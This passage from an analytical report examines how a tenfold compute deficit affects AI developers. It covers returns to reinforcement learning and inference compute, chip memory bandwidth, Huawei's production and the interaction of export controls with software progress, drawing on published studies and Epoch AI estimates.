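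On MMLU-Pro, curves fitted to earlier models also fit later ones well. This matches the "secret sauce" regression, which found shared progress between the first and second periods but none between the second and third. From about mid-2024 to early 2025, a developer short of compute could expect little help from better methods on MMLU-Pro. On MATH Level 5, the attainable score kept rising, but mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute. New methods may therefore have helped the leaders more than a developer with much less compute.

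Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of compute on ECI scores instead of on a single test. In their regression, a model's score rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase, which is almost the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a 15-point deficit is a lag of about 13 months. For models without reasoning training, the rate was only six points a year, so the same deficit would be a lag of two and a half years.

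Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the index's underlying scale from benchmark results without assuming how capability depends on compute or time. But Cunningham and colleagues describe a regression on compute alone, so if later models have both more compute and better software, the 15 points partly reflect the better software. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024.

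That scarcity is most serious for reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded the ten in their data, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while reasoning. When the ten were included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though training compute was still the largest factor. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques could replace nine-tenths of pretraining compute. That would be a tenfold gain, more than all the shared progress Mertens and colleagues measured in the preceding two years. To estimate how much capability a developer of reasoning models loses in a chip shortage, researchers would need to know how much compute went into reinforcement learning and how much each model used to answer the test questions.

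## Returns to reinforcement learning

Until late 2024, reinforcement learning (RL) was a finishing step in language model training and used little compute. It now takes a large share of some training budgets. Researchers have studied the returns to RL compute for only a few years and still disagree about how those returns change as compute increases.

### Where the compute goes

In each cycle of RL, the model generates attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts usually takes most of the chips. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. In each cycle, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, writing up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt.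 A program marked each attempt right or wrong by checking its final answer. A typical run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model.

Scoring an attempt takes little compute when a program can check the answer, but more when a model has to judge the work. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the model being trained as its own judge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) notes that a larger model needs more compute for every token, so the same compute budget allows fewer attempts or fewer updates.

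RL provides very little feedback for the compute it uses. A model pretraining on 14,000 tokens of text makes 14,000 predictions, and training can correct each one, whereas a 14,000-token attempt at a mathematics problem in RL receives a single mark. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

A mark also carries less information when the result is predictable. Each mark carries one bit if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds 99% of the time. Common RL methods compare each attempt with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same mark. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts, all 16 will fail in 85% of cases. RL is therefore inefficient on tasks that the pretrained model almost never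 completes, and more so when each attempt is long.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of RL compute:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]**

R₀ is the starting score and C is the RL compute used so far. A is the ceiling, the score the model would reach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

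The researchers tested the formula by predicting the later part of long runs from the earlier part. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on the eight-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, with a ceiling of 0.645 and a steepness of 1.7, closely predicted the rest. The formula also worked for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, when fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

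With a steepness of 1.7, the cost of a tenfold deficit depends almost entirely on how far along the curve the leader is:

| Leader's RL compute | Leader's share of the possible gain | Share for a follower with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 2% |
| 3.2 × C_mid | 88% | 12% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 50% |
| 100 × C_mid | nearly 100% | 98% |

The values in the first two rows are approximate, because the formula leaves out the earliest part of training, when scores rise quickly. In the last row, the follower has lost almost nothing. But this curve describes one model training repeatedly on one set of problems. A leader that has reached the ceiling can move to a larger model or harder problems, where its extra compute is useful again.

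Some design choices raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by removing small mismatches between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model. A different update formula, larger batches and larger models also raised it considerably. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final score.

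Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Letting some chips generate new attempts while others updated the model left fewer idle, so the model reached about the same ceiling with less compute. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, reversing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling and mostly affected efficiency.

A developer with a poor recipe can therefore get stuck at a low level of performance that more chips won't raise. A follower can avoid this by copying a published recipe, but finding a better one takes compute. Small experiments can be misleading, since runs with small batches did better at first but fell behind later. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for the whole study.

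### A straight line

Other researchers use a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points:

**R = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)**

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain in score from a tenfold increase in compute. Under this law, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute scores b points lower, however much compute the leader has.

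The two laws are compatible over a limited range because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight line because most of its runs ended long before the curve levelled off, too early to estimate a ceiling reliably.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the straight line and the S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two fits were almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, using nearly twice the original compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

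So a developer can't tell from a good fit to past results alone whether the next tenfold increase in compute will be worthwhile. The developer has to continue the run until the curve bends. A power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining, was fitted to the first half of Khatri and colleagues' longest run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model's score levelled off near 65%.

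Scores may keep rising for longer on a measure that has no maximum. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, not language models, to play two video games. They scored each network by how often it beat the others' results on the same game levels, and converted these wins into Elo ratings. The ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, this means a network with ten times the compute would do better about four times in five. The trend held when they extended it to 100 times more compute. But in one of the games the best network size did not grow smoothly with compute, and they argue that some RL environments may have no scaling law.

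### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The best-known estimate for frontier models comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One chart plots scores on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, against RL compute, and the other plots them against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord reads each as covering about a hundredfold range.

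Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take four tenfold increases in compute (10,000 times as much) instead of two. In a later OpenAI chart, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and its successor o3, which is consistent with this estimate.

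Ord then compares RL with pretraining, using other researchers' estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance as much as a roughly thousandfold increase in inference compute. From this and the AIME result, Ord concludes that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to deliver the same improvement. In October 2025, Ord therefore expected cheap RL scaling to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

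Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The figure comes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and RL methods have probably improved since. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method, though their experiments were at a much smaller scale. If OpenAI has doubled its slope, the same improvement on AIME would take 100 times the compute rather than 10,000.

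Commenters on the forum version of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) also questioned whether sparse feedback alone explains the flatter curve. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve would shift sideways but keep its slope. For sparse feedback to flatten the curve, the feedback has to become sparser during training.

Longer attempts could cause this. As DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The commenter who raised this point guessed that a GPT-sized improvement would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much. Ord agreed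 that the original explanation was incomplete.

Ord argues that RL mainly helps models make good use of longer reasoning, so developers pay for RL once but pay for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI largely agrees, but adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not complete with any amount of inference. A comparison based on one mathematics test leaves out the value of those tasks.

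Ord's pessimism about RL scaling is partly good news for a developer short of chips. A slope of 60 points per 10,000-fold increase in RL compute is 15 points per tenfold increase, so a model with a tenth of the leader's RL compute would score about 65% when the leader's scored 80%. By Ord's estimate, it could make up the difference by reasoning for about three times as long on each problem. If Epoch AI is right that RL now has a steeper slope, the same shortage would lower the model's score by more. If RL scales badly, denying a rival the chips for it achieves less, unless the leader can put its own chips to better use elsewhere.

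### Better pretraining makes RL more effective

Studying pretraining and RL separately misses how they interact. Shen and colleagues measured this interaction in chess, where it was feasible to vary both. They pretrained models with between five million and one billion parameters on human games, trained them on worked examples of chess reasoning, and then used RL on puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every correct move. They ran RL on four of the model sizes, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

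Better pretraining helped in two ways. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster with each further increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues combine these effects in one formula:

**score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)**

C_RL is the compute spent on RL. The function f gives the score at the reference amount of RL compute, and g gives the number of points each tenfold increase adds.

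In an illustration with invented numbers, a leader scores 30 at the reference point and gains 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Weaker pretraining lowers these figures to 24 and 12.

| Developer | Score at the reference point | Gain per tenfold increase in RL | RL compute, relative to the reference | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 30 | 15 | 1,000 | 75 |
| A tenth of the RL compute | 30 | 15 | 100 | 60 |
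| A tenth of the pretraining compute | 24 | 12 | 1,000 | 60 |
| A tenth of both | 24 | 12 | 100 | 48 |

The deficit compounds because weak pretraining also reduces what the follower gets from RL. If both developers had stopped at the reference point, the difference in pretraining would have cost 6 points. After a thousandfold increase in RL it costs 15. To reach 75 by RL alone, the developer with a tenth of the pretraining compute would need about 18 times the leader's RL compute. (The combined loss in the last row is 27 points rather than 30, because the RL that the follower misses would have helped its weaker model less.)

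Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text. They compared 14 versions trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens before RL. Khatri and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than their smaller model and outperformed it with a sixth of the RL compute.

RL is also a poor substitute for some of what pretraining provides. In the chess experiments, it steadily raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first attempt. But for the larger models it barely changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often helped more than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made models more likely to play correct moves they already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led them to a correct move that had been very unlikely, but it also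 reinforced wrong moves.

Language models show a similar but less consistent pattern. Cheng and colleagues found that RL often raised first-attempt scores on mathematics while lowering the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On one planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A follower with weak pretraining can still use RL to make its model more reliable, but the model often has fewer abilities for RL to strengthen.

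The best share of compute for RL also grew with the budget. Shen and colleagues' fitted law gives RL about 20% of total compute at the budget where the best model has 50 million parameters, and 28% where it has 680 million. Their simulated budgets end at 10^21 FLOP, over a hundred thousand times less than the largest training runs, so the share may not keep growing at larger scales. In the simplified mathematical model of training in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share first rises with the total budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

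### From DeepSeek-R1 to expensive RL

DeepSeek-R1 showed how cheap RL could be at first. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training had taken only 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of V3's total, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. RL for R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the compute used for the base model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that comes to about $300,000. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800 chips could have done this RL in three days.

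Epoch AI had earlier estimated that R1's RL took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the pretraining compute. That is probably too high, because doing that much work in 147,000 chip-hours would have required the chips to run faster than their rated speed for 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek used about $300,000 of RL compute to produce a model with scores very similar to o1's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained in January 2025 that this was possible because RL spending was still so small that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He called this a unique "crossover point", and said companies were already working to spend hundreds of millions.

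The compute used for the final run does not include the research that led to it. A single experiment on RL methods can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Epoch AI says developers may have to run many such experiments to learn which problems and rewards work. The study by Khatri and colleagues used nearly three times as many GPU-hours as R1's RL training, on newer and much faster chips.

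US companies scaled up RL quickly. OpenAI announced o3 within months of o1 and used ten times as much training compute for it. The increase was almost certainly in RL compute. In July 2025, a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the model's RL had taken as much compute as its pretraining. Ord guessed in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

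DeepSeek has also put more compute into RL, though from a lower base. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, it used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, activates 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, three times as much as V3. If DeepSeek again used a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining, its RL compute would be about six times what it used for R1.

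V4's training also shows why the compute used for RL adds up. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own RL on a subject such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them. Cheng and colleagues found that after RL on the same mathematics problems, a Qwen model and a Gemma model both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. These results suggest that a developer may have to run RL on each subject in which it wants reliable gains, though one with few chips can choose fewer subjects.

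US developers disclosed little about RL spending in 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps.

The available figures suggest that the gap in RL compute can be much wider than the gap in pretraining compute. If half of Grok 4's estimated training compute went to RL, xAI used several hundred times as much RL compute as DeepSeek did for V3.2. Yet the two models have nearly the same ECI score. V3.2 came out five months later and could draw on better methods, and the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. Even so, the similar scores are hard to reconcile with steep returns to RL compute alone.

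### When a chip shortage starts to matter

Whether a poorer developer can match a rival's RL depends on how much the rival spends. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and the follower uses 10:

| Leader's RL compute | Increase in the leader's total | Increase in the follower's total if it matches this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 2-fold |
| 100 | 2-fold | 11-fold |

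The first row resembles the situation when DeepSeek trained R1. The follower has enough compute to do as much RL as the leader, so the tenfold gap in total compute hardly matters at this stage of training. In the last row, the follower cannot match the leader without far more chips. If, like the leader, it splits its compute equally between pretraining and RL, it has a tenth of the leader's compute for each.

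In early 2025, RL required good researchers and a strong pretrained model, but only a few days on a cluster the developer already had, so export controls did little to limit it. Chips matter more now that leading developers spend heavily on RL, which makes R1's success weak evidence about the controls' effect today. How much more chips matter depends on the slope that Ord and Epoch AI dispute.

The lag should grow as well. When RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, as it did from o1 to o3, a developer with a tenth of the leader's RL compute was using as much as the leader had used four months earlier. Epoch AI expected this growth to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, once RL took up a large part of the budget. At that rate a tenfold increase takes 20 months, so the lag would be 20 months, or 11 if better software also triples the effectiveness of compute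 each year.

Controls that restrict only the most advanced chips may hold back RL less than pretraining. Most of the work in RL is generating attempts, which is a form of inference, and Chinese developers already use Huawei chips for inference. The chips that generate attempts also don't need to stay exactly in step with those that update the model. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the updates run up to eight steps ahead of the generation. A developer could therefore try to save its best chips for the updates and generate attempts on weaker ones, although small numerical differences between the two systems can damage training.

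A shortage of good tasks could also make chips less important. RL needs problems that are hard but not impossible for the model, along with a reliable way to score the answers, and Epoch AI notes that developers may struggle to find or create enough of them. Once a leader's model has learned most of what it can from its tasks, more compute adds little. A follower with similar tasks could then match it on those tasks, as in the last row of the S-curve table, but would fall behind again if the leader used its spare compute to generate harder ones.

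## Returns to compute spent running models

A developer can use inference compute for longer reasoning about one problem, many attempts at the same problem, or more copies of the model doing separate work. A tenfold deficit lowers a test score by roughly 15 to 20 points in the first two cases and cuts the amount of work done by about nine-tenths in the third.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token uses compute. Scores usually rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens until they get close to the maximum. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed starting point, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MATH Level 5, the newer model could make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added 28 percentage points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning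 more than ten times as long added 15 points.

If a developer had to cut its model's reasoning to a tenth of the usual length, a score of 80% on MATH Level 5 might fall to about 61%. But a developer short of chips can still use full-length reasoning on the few problems it cares about most, leaving less compute for everything else. A leader with ten times as many chips also can't finish a long chain of reasoning ten times as fast, because each token depends on the ones before it.

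### Many attempts

A model can also try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance and 100 attempts make success almost certain. When p is 0.1%, 100 attempts give only about a 10% chance.

A test contains problems of both kinds. The first few attempts solve the easy ones and later attempts face a harder remainder, so progress on the whole test is slower than on any one problem. Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that the share of problems solved at least once often follows an exponentiated power law:

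**share solved = exp(−a × k^−b)**

The constant a sets the share solved on the first attempt, and b sets how quickly further attempts help. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. A curve of this form through those two results has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It predicts 39% with 25 attempts, so cutting the attempts from 250 to 25 would lower the share solved by 17 percentage points.

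These gains depend on recognising a correct answer. A program can test code or check a formal proof, but for most other work the developer has to choose between answers without knowing which is right. Brown and colleagues found that results from majority voting and trained scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers to problems the model had previously failed.

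### More copies

The number of separate tasks that AI models can handle at once grows almost in proportion to compute. With the same models and equally good software, a country with a tenth of the chips can serve about a tenth of the users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match US ones within the year, but argued that the real US advantage was having roughly ten times the compute, enough to run proportionally more "AI employees". It compares chips to production lines, since a company with few of them can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers.

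| Use of inference compute | Leader | Follower with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, MATH Level 5 | 80% | 61% |
| Many attempts, SWE-bench Lite | 56% | 39% |
| Separate tasks with the same model | 1,000 agents | about 100 agents |

The number of agents also depends heavily on the model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's AI chips could run if companies used all the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can run all 168 hours of the week, that would take about 33 million to 167 million agents at a time. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion.

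A follower with a tenth of this hardware could therefore run 190 million V4 Pro agents, more than the leader could run if it used only the best models. The leader could also switch to models that need less compute, which would let it run ten times as many agents as the follower again. The follower can match the leader's number of agents only if it accepts weaker ones than the leader's.

A country with a tenth of the agents may also get more than a tenth of the value, because it will give them the most valuable work first. With the elasticity of 0.3 from the first example of diminishing returns, the follower would still get half the leader's output. Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough demand for so many agents, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts a shortage if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through long documents or large programs.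 It predicts that the best models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to smaller ones. The follower would lose much more from its compute deficit in a shortage than in a glut.

When many agents work on one problem, some of the work may have to happen in sequence. If that part is 5% and the rest divides perfectly, 1,000 agents finish about 20 times as fast as one agent, and 100 agents about 17 times as fast. A follower with a tenth of the agents would therefore lose only 14% of the speed. A search that splits into thousands of independent parts would slow down much more with the same deficit. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large teams of agents will greatly increase what AI can do. If Naam is right, a shortage of agents mainly reduces how much work a country gets done, and has less effect on the hardest problem it can solve.

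### Trading training for inference

Because longer reasoning and repeated attempts raise scores, a developer can sometimes make up for a weaker model by running it longer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this tradeoff in the board game Hex, using programs that search through possible moves before they play. With ten times the training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) surveyed several techniques and found that, very roughly, a developer could use a tenth of the training compute in exchange for ten times the inference compute or somewhat more, but only over a limited range.

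Suppose that using ten times as much compute per task makes up for using a tenth as much in training. A leader uses 1,000 units of compute for training and 1 unit per task, while a follower uses 100 units for training and needs 10 units per task to get the same results. The follower saves 900 units in training but uses 9 more on every task, so it uses less compute overall only if it runs fewer than 100 tasks.

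If the follower is also short of chips for inference, the two deficits multiply. With 10,000 units a month for inference, the leader uses one unit per task and completes 10,000 tasks. The follower has 1,000 units and uses ten per task, so it completes 100, a hundredth as many.

Comparing newer models with older ones gives a rough measure of the same exchange. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach that score at its low reasoning setting. Tokens from o4-mini were cheaper, so reaching the score with the older model cost only about three times as much. On this evidence, a developer eight months behind could match this result at three times the cost. But GPT-5.2 could score higher by reasoning for longer, and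 o4-mini was already on its high setting.

Substituting inference compute for pretraining compute works best when the weaker model already succeeds some of the time. Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model with extra inference could beat one 14 times as large on mathematics problems that the small model sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was the better use of compute.

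Tasks that are rare, valuable and easy to check therefore suit a follower, and some cyberattacks are of this kind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Working from security patches that had not yet reached users, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A country could build many such attacks even with a severe shortage of chips. The researchers could not reproduce the result with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

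### Does the cost of longer reasoning last?

Ord's comparison of the two Claude models was an attempt to find out how much of the recent progress in AI comes from inference. Ord first estimated how well the reasoning model would do with answers as short as the older model's, and credited that improvement to RL. The rest of the gain came from longer reasoning:

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
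|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier divided the gains about equally between RL and longer reasoning. They compared the older model with the reasoning model when its reasoning mode was off. Ord points out that even with reasoning off, the reasoning model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from extra inference.

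Ord takes the result to mean that recent progress has a lasting cost, because a model that needs 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to run, no matter how many customers the company has.

The gain required both RL and longer answers, so the percentages depend on which is added first. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so if Ord had increased the length first, he would have attributed most of the gain to RL. The evidence also comes from one pair of models. None of this affects the argument about cost, because someone has to pay for the longer answers however the gain is divided.

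Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost is real but may not last. The price of reaching a given capability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, because developers get the same ability from smaller models, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better software and chips. In the FrontierMath example, the fall is about fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives the illustration of a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it and, at the tenfold rate, would cost $500 two years later. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a further study, which found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any earlier transformative technology.

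Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline. Epoch AI notes that small models distilled from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in other uses, and that a capable agent probably has a minimum size. Prices also change with competition and profit margins, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to isolate the technical progress in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*. They got broadly similar but much noisier results when they repeated the analysis on three more benchmarks.

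Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since new capabilities can be expensive at first and cheap a year or two later. This helps a follower that is willing to wait. If the leader can serve a capability to 100 million people today, a follower with a tenth of the compute could serve it to as many people in 12 to 17 months without adding chips. It would probably take longer, because part of the price decline comes from newer chips that the follower may be unable to buy. Meanwhile, the leader would be using its compute for newer and more demanding tasks.

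### Why FLOP can mismeasure the deficit

A tenfold compute gap usually refers to arithmetic capacity, but memory bandwidth often limits inference. To produce a token, the hardware has to read every active parameter from memory. If each parameter takes one byte, an H100 can read DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters about 68 times a second, while its arithmetic units could in principle handle about 20,000 tokens a second. A chip that served only one user would therefore leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

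Developers reduce this waste by serving many requests together, so that the chip can use the parameters it reads for more than one request. But each request has its own stored context, a record of everything the model has read and written so far. That context takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for each new token. Coding agents have especially long contexts. The largest models also need several chips, which exchange data for every token and can lose a lot of time if the links between them are slow.

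*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication as well as arithmetic. On the agent workloads the index models, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Fast links between chips explain some of the difference. Each chip in a connected system of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a closely related chip in a group of eight.

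If a leader has 40,000 GB300s and a follower has 10,000 H100s, the leader has ten times the arithmetic speed but 100 times the capacity to run agents. A country's actual stock includes many older chips, so the gap between these two ratios would be smaller, though it may be growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown much faster than their 8-bit computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

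Under current rules, the H200 is roughly the most powerful chip that the US will consider licensing for export to China. It has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports benchmark results in which each GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and each H200 ran 1.4, a ratio of about 41. For the same electric power, the ratio was about 24. Nvidia has an interest in making its newest product look good, and the ratio would be different for short conversations or smaller models. Still, a buyer of H200s would be much further behind in running large agents than the chip's arithmetic speed suggests.

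Counting FLOP can also overstate a deficit. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, to stay below the US limits of the time, but gave it slightly faster memory. H20s are quite good at generating tokens, but counting FLOP makes a stock of them look almost useless. RAND cites the H20 as a chip whose strength in deployment helped provide new reasoning capabilities in China.

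Capacity also depends on the speed users will accept. Nexithon Technologies describes tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer system, in which five simultaneous requests each received about 161 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests, each received 32, but total output was 61 times as high. The wait for the first token also rose, from about 0.2 seconds to nine seconds for the slowest tenth of requests. A developer short of chips can serve many more people if they accept slower responses, and the delay matters little for overnight work but a great deal for a conversation.

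Better storage can also recover some capacity. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight Nvidia chips with 512 coding sessions open. Without extra storage, 60% of the work of reading context was repetition. Keeping old context on ordinary solid-state drives raised output per chip 3.7-fold. A follower with a large serving deficit and an inefficient system could make up part of the deficit this way, but the leader can buy the same drives.

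### How many users Chinese developers can serve

There is no public count of the agents or users Chinese developers can serve, but chip production figures give some idea of the constraint. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's best chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of its B300. In total, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030.

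The ratio of 25 compares two companies' production in one year. It leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad, so the deficit in total serving capacity should be smaller. But Nvidia's advantage in memory and links between chips could make the deficit larger for running agents than for arithmetic alone.

Huawei is trying to compensate by building larger systems. It plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, whereas Nvidia connects 72 with very fast links. Somala and Bye explain that full-speed links between thousands of chips would be impractical, so Huawei gives nearby chips more bandwidth than distant ones. How well this works for inference will depend on how much of a model's communication engineers can keep between nearby chips.

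Other Chinese companies are designing chips for inference. Iluvatar CoreX published benchmarks in which its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected tasks, including long-context work, according to DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026). Because the company selected the tests, they are weak evidence of general performance. Even if the chip is as good as the results suggest, its effect on China's serving capacity will depend on how many the company can get made and how much high-bandwidth memory it can obtain for them.

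## Software progress and borrowed capability

A developer that can't get more chips can try to do more with the ones it has, through better algorithms and data. But the leader can use better software too, so an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more:

**effective ratio = R × (leader's gain / follower's gain)**

If a new method improves both developers' efficiency equally, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's doesn't change. If it triples only the follower's efficiency, a tenfold ratio falls to 3.3. If it triples the follower's efficiency but makes the leader six times as efficient, the ratio rises from 10 to 20.

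A Chinese developer can match last year's best US model with a tenth of the compute without narrowing the gap, because the leading US developer may have made the same efficiency gain and used it to train a better model.

### How fast software improves

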